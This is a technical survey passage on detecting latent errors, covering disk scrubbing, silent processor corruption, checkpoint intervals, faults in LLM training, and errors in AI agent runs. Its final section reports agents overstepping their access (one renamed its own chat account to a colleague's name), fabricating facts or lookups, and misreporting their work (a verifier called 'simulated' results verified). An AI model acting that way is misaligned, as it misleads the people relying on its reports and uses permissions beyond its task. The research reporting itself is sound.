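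Local and accelerated scrubbing also react to the first error, but they do not find that error any sooner than sequential scrubbing does. The other errors are usually close by, so a sequential scrubber would soon find them too. On the NetApp data, neither method was noticeably better than sequential scrubbing.

In their conference talk, Schroeder and colleagues reported that staggered scrubbing shortened the mean time to error detection, the average time between an error and its discovery, by 10–35% with no additional reads. At the usual scrub intervals of one to two weeks, the reduction was 10–20%, or 30 to 70 hours, and it was larger at longer intervals. The study did not measure how much less data an array would lose.

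The gain from staggering also depends on when the errors arose. The main simulation assumed that each error arose when it was detected. The gain stayed the same or increased when errors found close together were assumed to have arisen together. It fell to 2–5% under the unlikely assumption that all errors arose independently.

### Mean latent error time

In *A Clean-Slate Look at Disk Scrubbing*, Oprea and Juels (2010) proposed staggered scrubbing and chose to minimise a different measure, **mean latent error time**. This is the average share of a disk's operating time during which it has at least one undetected sector error. If a disk has one burst of errors in two years and a scrubber finds them all after a week, the share is about 1%, however many errors the burst contained. This measure corresponds more closely to the danger in a rebuild, because one bad sector is enough to lose data.

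Their strategy also changes the scrubbing rate over a disk's life:

1. For the first 60 days, the scrubber may read slowly, because new disks in the NetApp study had slightly fewer errors.
2. It then reads at a constant rate, in staggered order, until it finds an error.
3. After an error, it reads much faster for a set period, starting with the 128 MB around the error and moving outwards.
4. It then returns to staggered order, at a rate that may differ from the one before the error. Each new error starts another fast period.

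Oprea and Juels simulated 100,000 disks of 500 GB for up to two years to find the best scrubbing rates. They reconstructed the error patterns from graphs in the NetApp study because the raw data were not public. The best strategy reduced mean latent error time by a factor of 2 to 20 compared with common schedules of one pass every two days to one a month, but by at most 30% compared with the best constant-rate sequential scrub. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right rate for the disk rather than from the order or the fast periods.

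The best scrubbing rate depended on whether reading a disk causes new errors. In one simulated case where use caused many errors, the best normal rate was 0.5 GB an hour, at which a full pass takes about six weeks, and the best rate after an error was 12.5 GB an hour. Where use caused few errors, the best rate was close to the maximum allowed, one pass a day.

Field evidence suggests that reading a disk does not cause sector errors. Schroeder and colleagues examined two years of data from five large groups of disks at Google and found no correlation between the number of reads or writes and the number of sector errors, though they did not consider the question settled. If reading is harmless, the main drawback of frequent scrubbing is that it slows down other work.

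### How scrubbing slows other work

Dropbox scrubs its data every two weeks, and scrubbing can cause more read traffic than all other activity combined, according to *Liquid Cloud Storage* (2017).

A disk's head can only be in one place at a time, so a program's request may have to wait for a scrub request to finish. Amvrosiadis, Oprea and Schroeder, in *Practical Scrubbing*, measured the effect on a program that read data in long runs, with pauses averaging a tenth of a second between requests. They gave the scrubber Linux's lowest priority, which lets it start only after the disk has been idle for 10 milliseconds. The program's throughput still fell by 20.6%. Pausing for at least 16 milliseconds after each scrub request avoided the slowdown but cut the scrubber's speed from 9 MB a second to 3 or less.

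Each request has a fixed time overhead, so very small requests waste time. The tested disks took about as long to check 64 KB as 1 KB. Larger requests make scrubbing faster still, but a program that needs the disk during one has to wait longer, up to about 50 milliseconds for a 4 MB request.

The best time to scrub is during a long idle period. In most of the recorded workloads that Amvrosiadis and colleagues studied, fewer than 15% of idle periods made up more than 80% of idle time. The longer a disk had been idle, the longer it was likely to remain so. Waiting until the disk had been idle for a set time, then scrubbing continuously until a program needed the disk, therefore worked better than using statistical forecasts. With a wait of 100 milliseconds, the scrubber could still use 60–90% of the idle time.

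The table shows simulated results for two of the workloads, with the wait and request size chosen for an average delay of 1 millisecond.

| Workload | Method | Request size | Scrubbing speed | Average delay per program request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News server | Linux lowest priority | 64 KB | 6 MB/s | 938 ms |
| News server | Wait 205 ms | 1,280 KB | 39 MB/s | 1 ms |
| Source-code server | Linux lowest priority | 64 KB | 13 MB/s | 7.7 ms |
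| Source-code server | Wait 22 ms | 3,072 KB | 74 MB/s | 1 ms |

Staggered scrubbing took no longer than sequential scrubbing when the disk was divided into at least 128 regions. Staggered scrubbing moves the head more, but sequential scrubbing has to wait almost a full rotation after each request because the next sector has already passed under the head.

The test disks held 36 to 300 GB and are no longer on sale, so the exact speeds are out of date. Larger disks make the problem harder. Scrubbing a 30 TB disk in two weeks requires reading an average of 25 MB a second.

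Oracle's Exadata database servers also scrub when idle and stop when the load rises. In an example from Oracle's *exadata disk scrubbing*, hard disks scrub at around 115 MB a second. At that rate, a 12 TB disk would take 29 hours. But a scrubber that always stops for other work may never finish a pass on a busy system, so operators need to monitor when each disk last completed a pass, as well as whether scrubbing is switched on.

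### Scrubbing according to a disk's health

Disks record problems such as failed reads and replaced sectors, and newer methods use these records to set the scrubbing rate. Mahdisoltani and colleagues trained models to predict whether a disk would have a sector error in the next week. On two types of hard disk, they predicted 70–90% of errors, with false alarms in 2% of error-free weeks. Scrubbing faster after a warning nearly halved the average time to detect an error, although the scrubber ran at the faster rate less than 2% of the time.

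False alarms do little harm here because a warning only leads to some extra reading. If one disk in a thousand has an error in a given week, a 2% false-alarm rate produces more than 20 false warnings for each correct one, which would be unacceptable if each warning led to replacing a disk.

Jiang, Huang and Zhou (2019), in *Scrub Unleveling*, lower the scrubbing rate for disks that seem healthy and raise it for those likely to have errors. A tutorial, *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2024), reports that this approach reduces scrubbing by almost 32%. The tutorial also describes Tier-Scrubbing, which concentrates on the high-risk areas within a disk. *Dynamic Adjustment of Disk Redundancy and Scrubbing Strategy With Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that sets the scrubbing rate and the amount of redundant data together.

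*Enterprise Disk Drive Scrubbing Based on Mondrian Conformal Predictors* (Vishwakarma, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that scrubs only 22.7% of disks. It marks failing disks for replacement, skips those it classifies as completely healthy, and ranks the rest by prediction confidence. This saves energy and time, but skipping disks is risky because their errors can go undetected for much longer. Suppose 10% of errors occur on skipped disks and remain there for a year, while scrubbing every two weeks finds the others after a week on average. The average error then lasts about six weeks, compared with one week if the operator scrubs every disk.

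Skipping disks also weakens the predictions, because a disk can record failed reads only when it is being read. A slow scrub of the healthy disks would limit both problems.

### Solid-state drives

Solid-state drives, which store bits as electric charge in flash memory cells, also develop unreadable data. *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives* (2025) explains that charge leaks away over time, repeated reads disturb the stored values, and wear from writing and erasing makes errors more frequent. Unlike a scratch on a hard disk, this damage often builds up gradually, so the drive's controller can detect a rising number of corrected bits and rewrite the data while they are still readable.

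In Google data that Mahdisoltani and colleagues analysed, 37% to 66% of the solid-state drives in three models had at least one uncorrectable error, a larger share than in any of the hard-disk models. These 480 GB solid-state drives used an older generation of flash that is no longer sold, so the percentages may not apply to current drives.

Because reads disturb flash cells, scrubbing a solid-state drive contributes to the errors it is meant to find. Controllers limit the damage by copying a block's data elsewhere after a certain number of reads. *Experimental Study on System-Level Performance Impact of Read Disturbance in Modern SSDs* (2026) gives 400,000 reads as an example limit. If a block has 2,000 pages and a scrub reads each page once, scrubbing alone would take 200 passes to reach that limit. Those passes would take nearly eight years at one every two weeks, or less than seven months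 at one a day.

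## Checking results before saving them in large computations

Scrubbing keeps stored data as the computer wrote them. It cannot detect a value that the processor calculated wrongly, because memory and disks store that value with check bits and checksums that match it. In a computation that runs for weeks, later results depend on earlier ones, so a single wrong value can spoil everything after it. Operators of large computers therefore test their processors regularly. They also save the state of a long computation from time to time as a **checkpoint**, so that they can return to it after an error, which is called a **rollback**.

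### Processors that compute wrong answers

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes "mercurial" processor cores at Google, which pass the manufacturer's tests but later give occasional wrong results, often without any error message. Most software does not allow for this, because it assumes that a processor either works correctly or stops. The defect may lie in one component of the core, so a small change to a program can make the core much more or less reliable. Mercurial cores are extremely rare, but Google has enough servers to notice the disruption they cause.

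One processor at Meta calculated 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156.24. As a result, rows went missing from a database and an application lost data. In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) put the rate of such faults at about one in a thousand devices. Earlier studies, which considered only radiation, had assumed one in a million.

These faults are hard to find because they depend on the numbers in the calculation. A faulty processor might multiply 3 by 5 correctly but give 10 when it multiplies 3 by 4. Voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age also matter. Dixit and colleagues ran the same calculation on a device every day, and it gave its first wrong answer after six months. A test can therefore miss a fault if it uses numbers that don't trigger it or runs too early.

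### Long tests on idle machines, short tests on busy ones

Meta tests its processors on two schedules. One tool, Fleetscanner, runs long tests when a machine is idle for maintenance, such as a software upgrade or a repair. According to Meta (2022), this happened about once every 180 days for an average machine. Another, Ripple, runs very short tests alongside the machine's normal work. The table compares the two tools for one family of processor defects.

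| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a test | Minutes | Hundreds of milliseconds at most |
| Number of tests | 68 million in about three years | 2.5 billion a month |
| Share of detected faults that it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool can find | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | 5 to 6 months | 15 days |

Ripple constantly switches the processor between test instructions and ordinary work, which exposes some faults that Fleetscanner misses. Fleetscanner can run tests that would be too disruptive on a machine in use.

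Using both tools finds more faults than using either alone, and finds them sooner on average than Fleetscanner alone. Suppose Ripple tests every machine every 15 days and Fleetscanner every 180 days. Ripple finds 77% of the faults after 7.5 days on average, and Fleetscanner finds the other 23% after an average of 90 days, so the overall average is about 27 days. Fleetscanner alone would take 90 days on average and miss 7% of the faults, and Ripple alone would miss 23%.

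Most of those 27 days come from the faults that only Fleetscanner can find, so shortening its interval helps most. Meta (2025) has cut it to 45–60 days. If the shares in the table still hold, the average latency falls to about 12 days. Meta has also added a third tool, Hardware Sentinel, which looks for signs of faulty cores in the errors that ordinary programs report, so it needs no tests of its own. Meta found that it outperformed the test-based methods by 41%.

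The percentages in the table count only faults that at least one of the two tools found. If the tools missed faults independently, both would have missed 2.3 faults for every 100 found (23 × 7/70). The true figure is probably higher, because Meta adapted many of Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's, and the two tools are likely to miss the same faults.

A more basic limit of fleet tests is that they find faulty cores but not the data those cores have already corrupted, as Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out. A core that becomes faulty in January but fails its test in March may have written wrong results for two months. Google's database Spanner also checks for errors as it handles data. *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* (2022) reports that the database detects or prevents silent corruption several times a week. An undetected error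 is temporary if it occurs during a read but permanent if it occurs during a write, so a good time to check is just before a write.

### How often to save

Consider first a crash, which everybody notices at once. A computation works for a time T, spends a time C on saving its state, and repeats. Crashes arrive at a rate λ, now for the whole machine. Each one destroys the work since the last save, which is T/2 on average. The share of time that the machine wastes is

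C/T + λT/2,

and the interval with the least waste is T = √(2C/λ). This is the square-root rule again, with the time for a save as the price of a check and one hour of lost work for each hour since the last save. Young published it for checkpoints in 1974. Daly later refined it to cover failures that strike while the machine is saving or restarting, which changes the interval very little when failures are rare.

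A silent error does not stop the machine, so it stays hidden until a check finds it. Suppose that the computation checks its results just before every save, and that each check takes a time V and finds every error. The machine then has to repeat the whole segment, no matter when in the segment the error occurred. The loss per error is therefore T, instead of the average of T/2 for an error that stops the machine immediately. The same calculation applies to Munford's production line, whose owner scraps everything made since the last good check.

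The example in the table assumes one error every 100 hours, a save of one minute and a check of two minutes.

| | Crash | Silent error, with a check before each save |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost per error | T/2 | T |
| Share of time wasted | C/T + λT/2 | (V + C)/T + λT |
| Best interval | √(2C/λ) | √((V + C)/λ) |
| Lowest waste | √(2Cλ) | 2√((V + C)λ) |
| Best interval in the example | 1.8 hours | 2.2 hours |
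| Lowest waste in the example | 1.8% | 4.5% |

If the check took no time, the best interval for silent errors would be 1.3 hours, shorter than the interval for crashes by a factor of √2. The check adds two minutes to each save, which lengthens the best interval. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026), by Zhao, Guo and colleagues, derives a related rule for language-model agents, with the interval counted in steps.

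The rule assumes that V does not depend on T. A physical simulation can meet this condition, for example by checking that total energy has stayed constant when it should. But if the only way to check a result is to compute it again, V equals T and checking doubles the total computing time. Operators then have to settle for repeating a sample of the work.

### When the checkpoint contains the error

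A computation that saves its state without checking it can store a silent error in the checkpoint. Rolling back to that checkpoint restores the error, and the machine repeats its work from incorrect data. The only remedy is to roll back to a checkpoint saved before the error occurred.

How many old checkpoints the operator needs depends on the detection latency. Suppose that an error comes to light at most L hours after it arises, and that the machine saves every T hours. In the worst case the error arises just before a save, and L/T checkpoints, rounded up, contain it by the time somebody notices. Adding one clean copy gives

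L/T (rounded up) + 1.

If a computation saves hourly and an error can go undetected for up to a day, the operator must keep 25 copies to be sure that one predates the error. Meta reports that the effects of some silent errors in AI training take weeks or months to appear. A delay of 30 days would require 721 hourly copies. The operator could instead keep hourly copies for the last day and daily copies for the rest of the 30 days, about 55 in all, but might then have to roll back up to a day further than necessary.

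The latency often has no firm upper limit. If it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten hours, and the machine saves every hour, the operator needs about 47 copies to have less than a 1% chance that none is clean.

The operator must also find out which copies are clean. If the operator can check a saved state directly, a binary search of 47 copies takes at most six checks. Recomputation doesn't allow a binary search, because a healthy machine that starts from a wrong copy reproduces the next wrong copy exactly. The results differ only for the segment in which the error arose, so the operator may have to repeat many segments to find it.

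A full check before every save avoids both problems. The latest checkpoint is then always clean. One copy is enough, as long as the machine keeps it until the next checkpoint is complete.

### Cheap checks between full ones

A full check may be too slow to run frequently, but a program can often add a quick test, such as a check for values outside a plausible range, that finds only some errors. This test takes time v and has detection coverage p. The computation still runs a full check before each save, so no known-bad state enters a checkpoint. The quick tests only reduce the work that an error wastes.

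Take one quick test halfway through the segment. An error in the second half still costs the whole segment. An error in the first half costs T/2 if the quick test finds it and T if it does not. Since the two halves are equally likely, the average loss is

T(1 − p/4).

With p = 80%, the loss falls by a fifth. If the best interval is used both with and without the quick test, the test is worthwhile when its time v is less than p/(4 − p) times V + C. For p = 80%, this limit is a quarter of the time for a full check and a save.

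With n quick tests, the average loss per error is fT, where

f = ½ × (1 + (2 − p)/((n − 1)p + 2)).

The factor f is 1 without quick tests and approaches ½, the value for a crash, as the number of tests grows. The formula assumes the best spacing, in which the first and last stretches of work are 1/p times as long as the ones in between. These stretches can be longer because an error in the first has the most chances to be caught and the last ends with a full check. The waste is now (V + C + nv)/T + λfT, and the best interval is √((V + C + nv)/(λf)).

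Suppose a silent error occurs once a week, a full check takes five minutes, a save takes 30 seconds, and a quick test takes 5 seconds and finds 80% of errors.

| Quick tests between saves | Best interval between saves | Time wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 hours | 4.7% |
| 1 | 4.4 hours | 4.2% |
| 3 | 4.9 hours | 3.9% |
| 8 | 5.5 hours | 3.8% |

Eight quick tests are optimal, but three give most of the benefit. With quick tests, it is also better to run the slower full check less often. If the same 20% of errors escapes every quick test, the gain is smaller, and the waste with eight tests is 4.0%.

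Extra full checks between saves can help in the same way, but only if a check takes less than half as long as a save. The best number of full checks per save is about √(C/V), where C is the time a save takes and V is the time a full check takes.

### A training run on 504 GPUs

Training a large AI model is one of the longest computations companies run today. Hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work in lockstep for weeks, so if one fails, the whole job usually stops.

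The infrastructure company Lablup published detailed figures from such a run in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). The cluster had 504 GPUs in 63 servers. In late 2025, 60 of the servers trained a model with 102 billion parameters, and the other three were spares. In 1,294 hours of training, 23 sessions ended abnormally, or one every 56.2 hours. The training had three phases, each using longer pieces of text than the last. The table applies Young's rule to each phase, and the overhead includes both time spent saving and lost work.

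| Text length (tokens) | Time per save | Actual interval | Best interval | Cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18 s | 133.5 min | 44.9 min | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32,000 | 31.7 s | 199 min | 59.7 min | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100,000 | 30 s | 81.5 min | 58.1 min | 1.82% | 1.72% |

In the last phase, saving took 30 seconds out of every 81.5 minutes, or 0.61%. The expected loss was half an interval every 56.2 hours, or 1.21%, for a total overhead of 1.82%. The interval was 40% longer than the best one, but this added only 0.10 percentage points because the overhead changes little near its minimum. In the first two phases, the interval was about three times the best length, and the overhead was 65% to 82% above the minimum.

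These figures come from the formula, but the run provides a rough check of it. The 23 sessions lost an average of 0.98 hours each, which added up to 1.7% of the training time. That average is close to half an interval in the first phase, 1.1 hours, and the first phase produced most of the checkpoints. Individual losses fit the model less well. Some were only a few minutes because operators had deliberately stopped the session just after a save, while unexpected failures often lost two to three hours.

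The formula also leaves out the time to restart, which does not depend on the interval. Loading a checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average, or about 1% of the 56.2 hours between failures. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when the system restarted the job automatically and 3.3 hours, or nearly 6% of the time between failures, when people restarted it. Faster restarts could therefore have saved more time than a perfect checkpoint interval.

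All 23 failures were ones that somebody noticed. The figures do not show how many silent errors occurred, and the 58-minute interval makes no allowance for them. A machine with crashes at a rate λ₁ and silent errors at a rate λ₂ wastes

(V + C)/T + λ₁T/2 + λ₂T

of its time if it checks before every save. Suppose the last phase had also had a silent error every two weeks and a one-minute check. The best interval would have been 87 minutes, and the lowest cost 3.4% instead of 1.72%. Most of the increase comes from the time for the checks and not from the errors, so a cheaper check would help more than more reliable chips.

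This cluster had enough storage to keep old checkpoints. Each took up about 1.3 terabytes, so 25 of them would have used 32 terabytes of a storage system that holds more than 2,200.

Larger machines fail more often. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection that a job on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes. If each save took 30 seconds, Young's rule would set the interval between saves at just under four minutes and about 27% of the machine's time would be wasted, although the approximation is poor when failures are this frequent. Operators of such machines need much faster saves and restarts. Kim and colleagues keep the model's state in the memory of the surviving hardware, so that a new process can take over without loading a checkpoint. In their simulation, a machine of that size still spent over 95% of its time on useful work. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at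 ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% for a real three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

### What faulty chips do to a model in training

In each training step, each chip calculates a **gradient**, which shows how to change the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to reduce its prediction errors. The chips combine their gradients and all apply the same update. A wrong value from one chip therefore enters every copy of the model and remains there for all later steps.

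Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). In 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, six of them from silent corruption. Both figures depend on what the operators could detect.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests. They paired each with a healthy server and trained identical models on both. Their software made healthy machines produce bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference within a pair came from a hardware error.

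On the worst server, nearly 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on several others fewer than one in a billion were. Errors came in bursts, separated by long periods of correct results. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than a hundred, but the errors changed the gradient as a whole by at most 5.1% of its size.

When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the faulty and healthy servers had almost identical training loss, the measure of prediction error that operators usually watch, but the models' weights drifted apart. One faulty server produced no errors for the first 450 steps, after which its model diverged about as quickly as the others. How fast the weights drifted had little to do with how often a server made errors, which suggests that even a small error can lead training to different weights.

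Errors that change the course of training do not necessarily make the finished model worse. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model further on sets of questions, and most of the faulty servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's. Their answers differed from that model's no more than if the training questions had been put in another order. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong in a test on which the healthy server's model scored 91%. Two other servers had similar jumps earlier in training and their models recovered, so the damage depended heavily on when the error occurred.

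These experiments used one server at a time and fairly short runs, so they may understate what happens over months on thousands of chips. The frequency of checking also affected the error rate. One server had errors at every step when the team compared results once per step, but very few when the team compared them after each part of the model, probably because the extra pauses reduced the load on the chips. A slower test may therefore miss faults that appear at full speed.

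### Replaying suspicious steps

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that checks only training steps with suspicious measurements. It immediately repeats each such step and compares checksums of the intermediate results from each chip. During the run, it repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats, or about one in every 6,700 steps overall, revealed real hardware errors.

More than nine in ten alarms were false, but a false alarm only requires repeating one step, so all the repeats together took about 0.25% of the computing. In earlier runs, finding a faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to discard many steps that might have been wrong. With the new method, it took at most a few minutes to find chips that had begun to make intermittent errors.

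The method can miss errors in two ways. It repeats only steps that look abnormal, but Ma and colleagues found that the loss can look normal while the weights drift, so the true error rate may be higher than one step in 6,700. Also, if a defect gives the same wrong answer every time, repeating the step on the same chip will reproduce the error, and only repeating it on a different chip will reveal it.

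In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) looked for better warning signs by deliberately injecting errors into the training of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Their detector checks every step for potentially harmful updates to the weights, so training has to repeat only the latest step after an alarm. Repeating that step effectively limited the damage.

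*TrainSDC* (2026) reports how many errors such a detector misses. The detector combines two checks, one of which recalculates part of the model's attention mechanism. When it finds an error, it requests a repeat of the step before the error can change the weights. The table shows the share of injected errors that the detector found in two small models.

| Wrong values per error | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
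|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 86% | 78% |
| All | 71% | 63% |

The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps without injected errors. It is thus a low-overhead but partial check. It misses small errors more often than large ones, so a chip that makes only small errors could escape detection for a long time. The results also depend on how realistic the injected errors are. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's individual logic gates and found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, so experiments that flip single bits do not represent these errors well.

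Ma and colleagues also tested a well-known check that adds checksums to the matrices being multiplied. The check did not reliably find errors on the faulty servers, and they concluded that repeating the calculation may be the best method. They suggest adding one group of chips to repeat the work of a different group at each step and compare the gradients.

If a job has 100 such groups, the extra one adds 1% to the computation. A group that makes an error at every step is caught after about 100 steps on average. If it makes an error only once in 100 steps, catching it takes about 10,000 steps on average. By then about 100 wrong gradients have entered the model, and the comparison does not show when the first one entered, so the operator still needs old checkpoints.

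## How long errors stay hidden in AI agents' runs

An AI agent works in a loop. The harness, the software around the language model, gives the model a context containing the task, the agent's earlier actions and their results. The model writes the next action, such as a command or a message. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the context and repeats the loop. If the model writes a false statement into the context, it reads that statement again at every later step. The statement may have no effect until an action depends on it, so it is a latent error. Error-correcting memory checks a word whenever it is read, but text has no check bits, so an agent can read a false statement many times without detecting the error.

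*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. Its task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. The agent took 98 actions in all, so it spent more than four fifths of the run falsely believing that it had asked Alex.

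### Ninety-five failed runs

To measure how common this pattern is, Wang and colleagues examined failed runs from two public collections. Most came from Who&When, which holds 184 failed attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialised agents such as a web surfer and a coder, produced 58 of these. CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a group of experts, produced the other 126. The second collection, MAD, added a few runs from other systems. The budget allowed for 96 runs. Excluding one that turned out to have a correct answer left 95, of which 29 came from Magentic-One, 59 from CaptainAgent and 7 from MAD.

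A protocol of about four pages defined 38 fields to fill in for each run. The most important was the origin, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Other fields covered any evidence that contradicted the error, who noticed the error and what they did. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run from beginning to end. Claude had to cite a specific place in the log for every step it named, so that a reader could check it.

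The study's main weakness is that no person annotated a sample for comparison. The team did compare its origins with existing human labels for the Who&When runs, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The origin was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. It was earlier than the label in 37 runs, often because a plan already contained the mistake that a later step acted on, and later in 11.

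This is only moderate support. Half of the CaptainAgent runs had about nine steps or fewer, and in a nine-step run two random guesses fall within one step of each other 31% of the time. Agreement dropped from 66% to 45% on the longer Magentic-One runs. Models are also generally poor at this task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on finding the first mistake in failed runs. Claude Opus 4.6 identified the exact step in 7% of software-engineering runs and 25% of computer-use runs, and no model exceeded a third on either.

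The human labels have problems too. A text search showed that a content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written, yet the human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator for 21 of them.

In the 88 Who&When runs, the median fault entered 0.18 of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 0.67 of the run. The gap was 18 steps for Magentic-One and 5 for CaptainAgent, with a maximum of 126. The protocol defines the symptom as the step where the wrong final answer appears or the run ends. The gap therefore measures detection latency under the simplest schedule, a single check at the end. It does not show how soon a good check could have found the error.

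In 42% of the runs, the error began with a wrong decision that the agent made despite having adequate information. In another 26%, it began when an agent made something up, such as a fact or a lookup it never performed.

### Evidence that no agent used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, and in 32 of those runs the evidence was already there when the fault entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 60 of the 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence in its input and did nothing. No agent mentioned it in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified.

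A problem was flagged in 29 runs, in 17 of them by the agent that had made the error or by its orchestrator. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but no response completely removed the wrong state. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the underlying belief, so the agent soon returned to the same loop.

These results look worse than they are because Wang and colleagues' sample contains only failed runs. A run in which an agent noticed and fixed its error would probably have succeeded, so it would not be in the sample. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents ignore evidence in general.

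*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs in which coding agents worked through a command line. A model drafted the labels, but two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label, with good agreement between them. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. The difference therefore lies in whether the agent uses the signals. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap, since their error messages are probably harder to act on.

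Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the restored agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop. An independent judge that reads the unused evidence could have detected 74% of the failures. These figures are judgements from the logs, as nobody reran the agents with either remedy in place.

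### When the first error comes and whether agents recover

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured errors under more controlled conditions, with nine models and 10,664 runs. The models, all old by now, ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3 and included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. In three of the tasks, the agent received a stream of instructions for keeping account balances, tracking a variable, or editing a short string. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at each one. A program had the right answer at every point, so there was no doubt about which steps were wrong.

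Rahman and colleagues studied more realistic tasks. Their 2,518 runs covered 1,851 computer-use tasks in a terminal, 565 software repairs and 102 biological data analyses, with models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families under several harnesses. Two people independently marked the first mistake, if any, in each run. They agreed well on whether a run contained a mistake and where the first one was (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77 and 0.73 respectively).

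| Study | Position of the first error | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Median 0.18 of the run | No response removed the wrong state (failed runs only) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Median step 7, in failed runs with a median of 27 steps | 71% of successful runs had recovered from an error |
| Mittal | About a third of the way through | Accuracy rarely recovered |
| Rahman and colleagues | Spread over many positions | 30.5% of runs with a mistake still solved the task |

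The first three studies put the first error well before the middle of the run, although they define it differently. Zhao and colleagues mark the error that decided the outcome, even if the agent had already made and corrected others. Rahman and colleagues found no typical position. In about 43% of their failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. Any label for where the error began in such runs is partly arbitrary.

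The two larger field studies agree more closely on recovery than the table suggests. If 71% of 610 successful runs and all 1,184 failed runs contained an error, then about 27% of the runs with an error ended in success, close to Rahman and colleagues' 30.5%.

That average combines very different recovery rates for different kinds of work. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of the software repairs but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. The software agents noticed fewer of their mistakes, but failing tests caught many of them anyway. In Mittal's string-editing task, the agent gets no signal that an edit was wrong, and one wrong edit spoils everything after it, so the lack of recovery is partly due to the task's design. Rahman and colleagues consider their recovery figures provisional because the samples were small.

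### Is the error rate constant?

If every step fails independently with the same probability p, the chance that all n steps are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a constant failure rate fitted agents' results on research-engineering tasks reasonably well when task length was measured by the time a person would need.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, and found a falling failure rate for every model. With Hamilton's typical shape parameter of 0.6, the rate drops by 24% each time the task length doubles. But these data compare different tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling rate even if the rate within each task is constant, because agents fail the hard tasks first,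 leaving the easy ones.

Within runs, Mittal's data point the other way. The constant-rate curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, yet accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last. On the tool task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 steps. At a constant rate it should have managed about 76% with 16 steps, and it managed 13%. (All the success rates on this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so there were probably only about 15 runs behind each.)

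The first error can come early in a run even if errors arrive at random at a constant rate. If a run has three errors on average, the first comes at a median of 0.21 of the run, because it is the first of several. But Wang and colleagues recorded a second independent fault in only about a third of their runs, and with so few faults a constant rate would put the median a little above 0.4. They found a median of 0.18, which suggests that faults do bunch early. Part of the effect may come from the length of the runs, since an agent that waits 81 turns for a reply prolongs the run and so makes its error look earlier.

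The evidence that errors follow one another is stronger. In the software repairs that Rahman and colleagues studied, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The share of mistakes that were new, rather than consequences of earlier ones, fell from 58% in the first third of the run to 39% in the last third.

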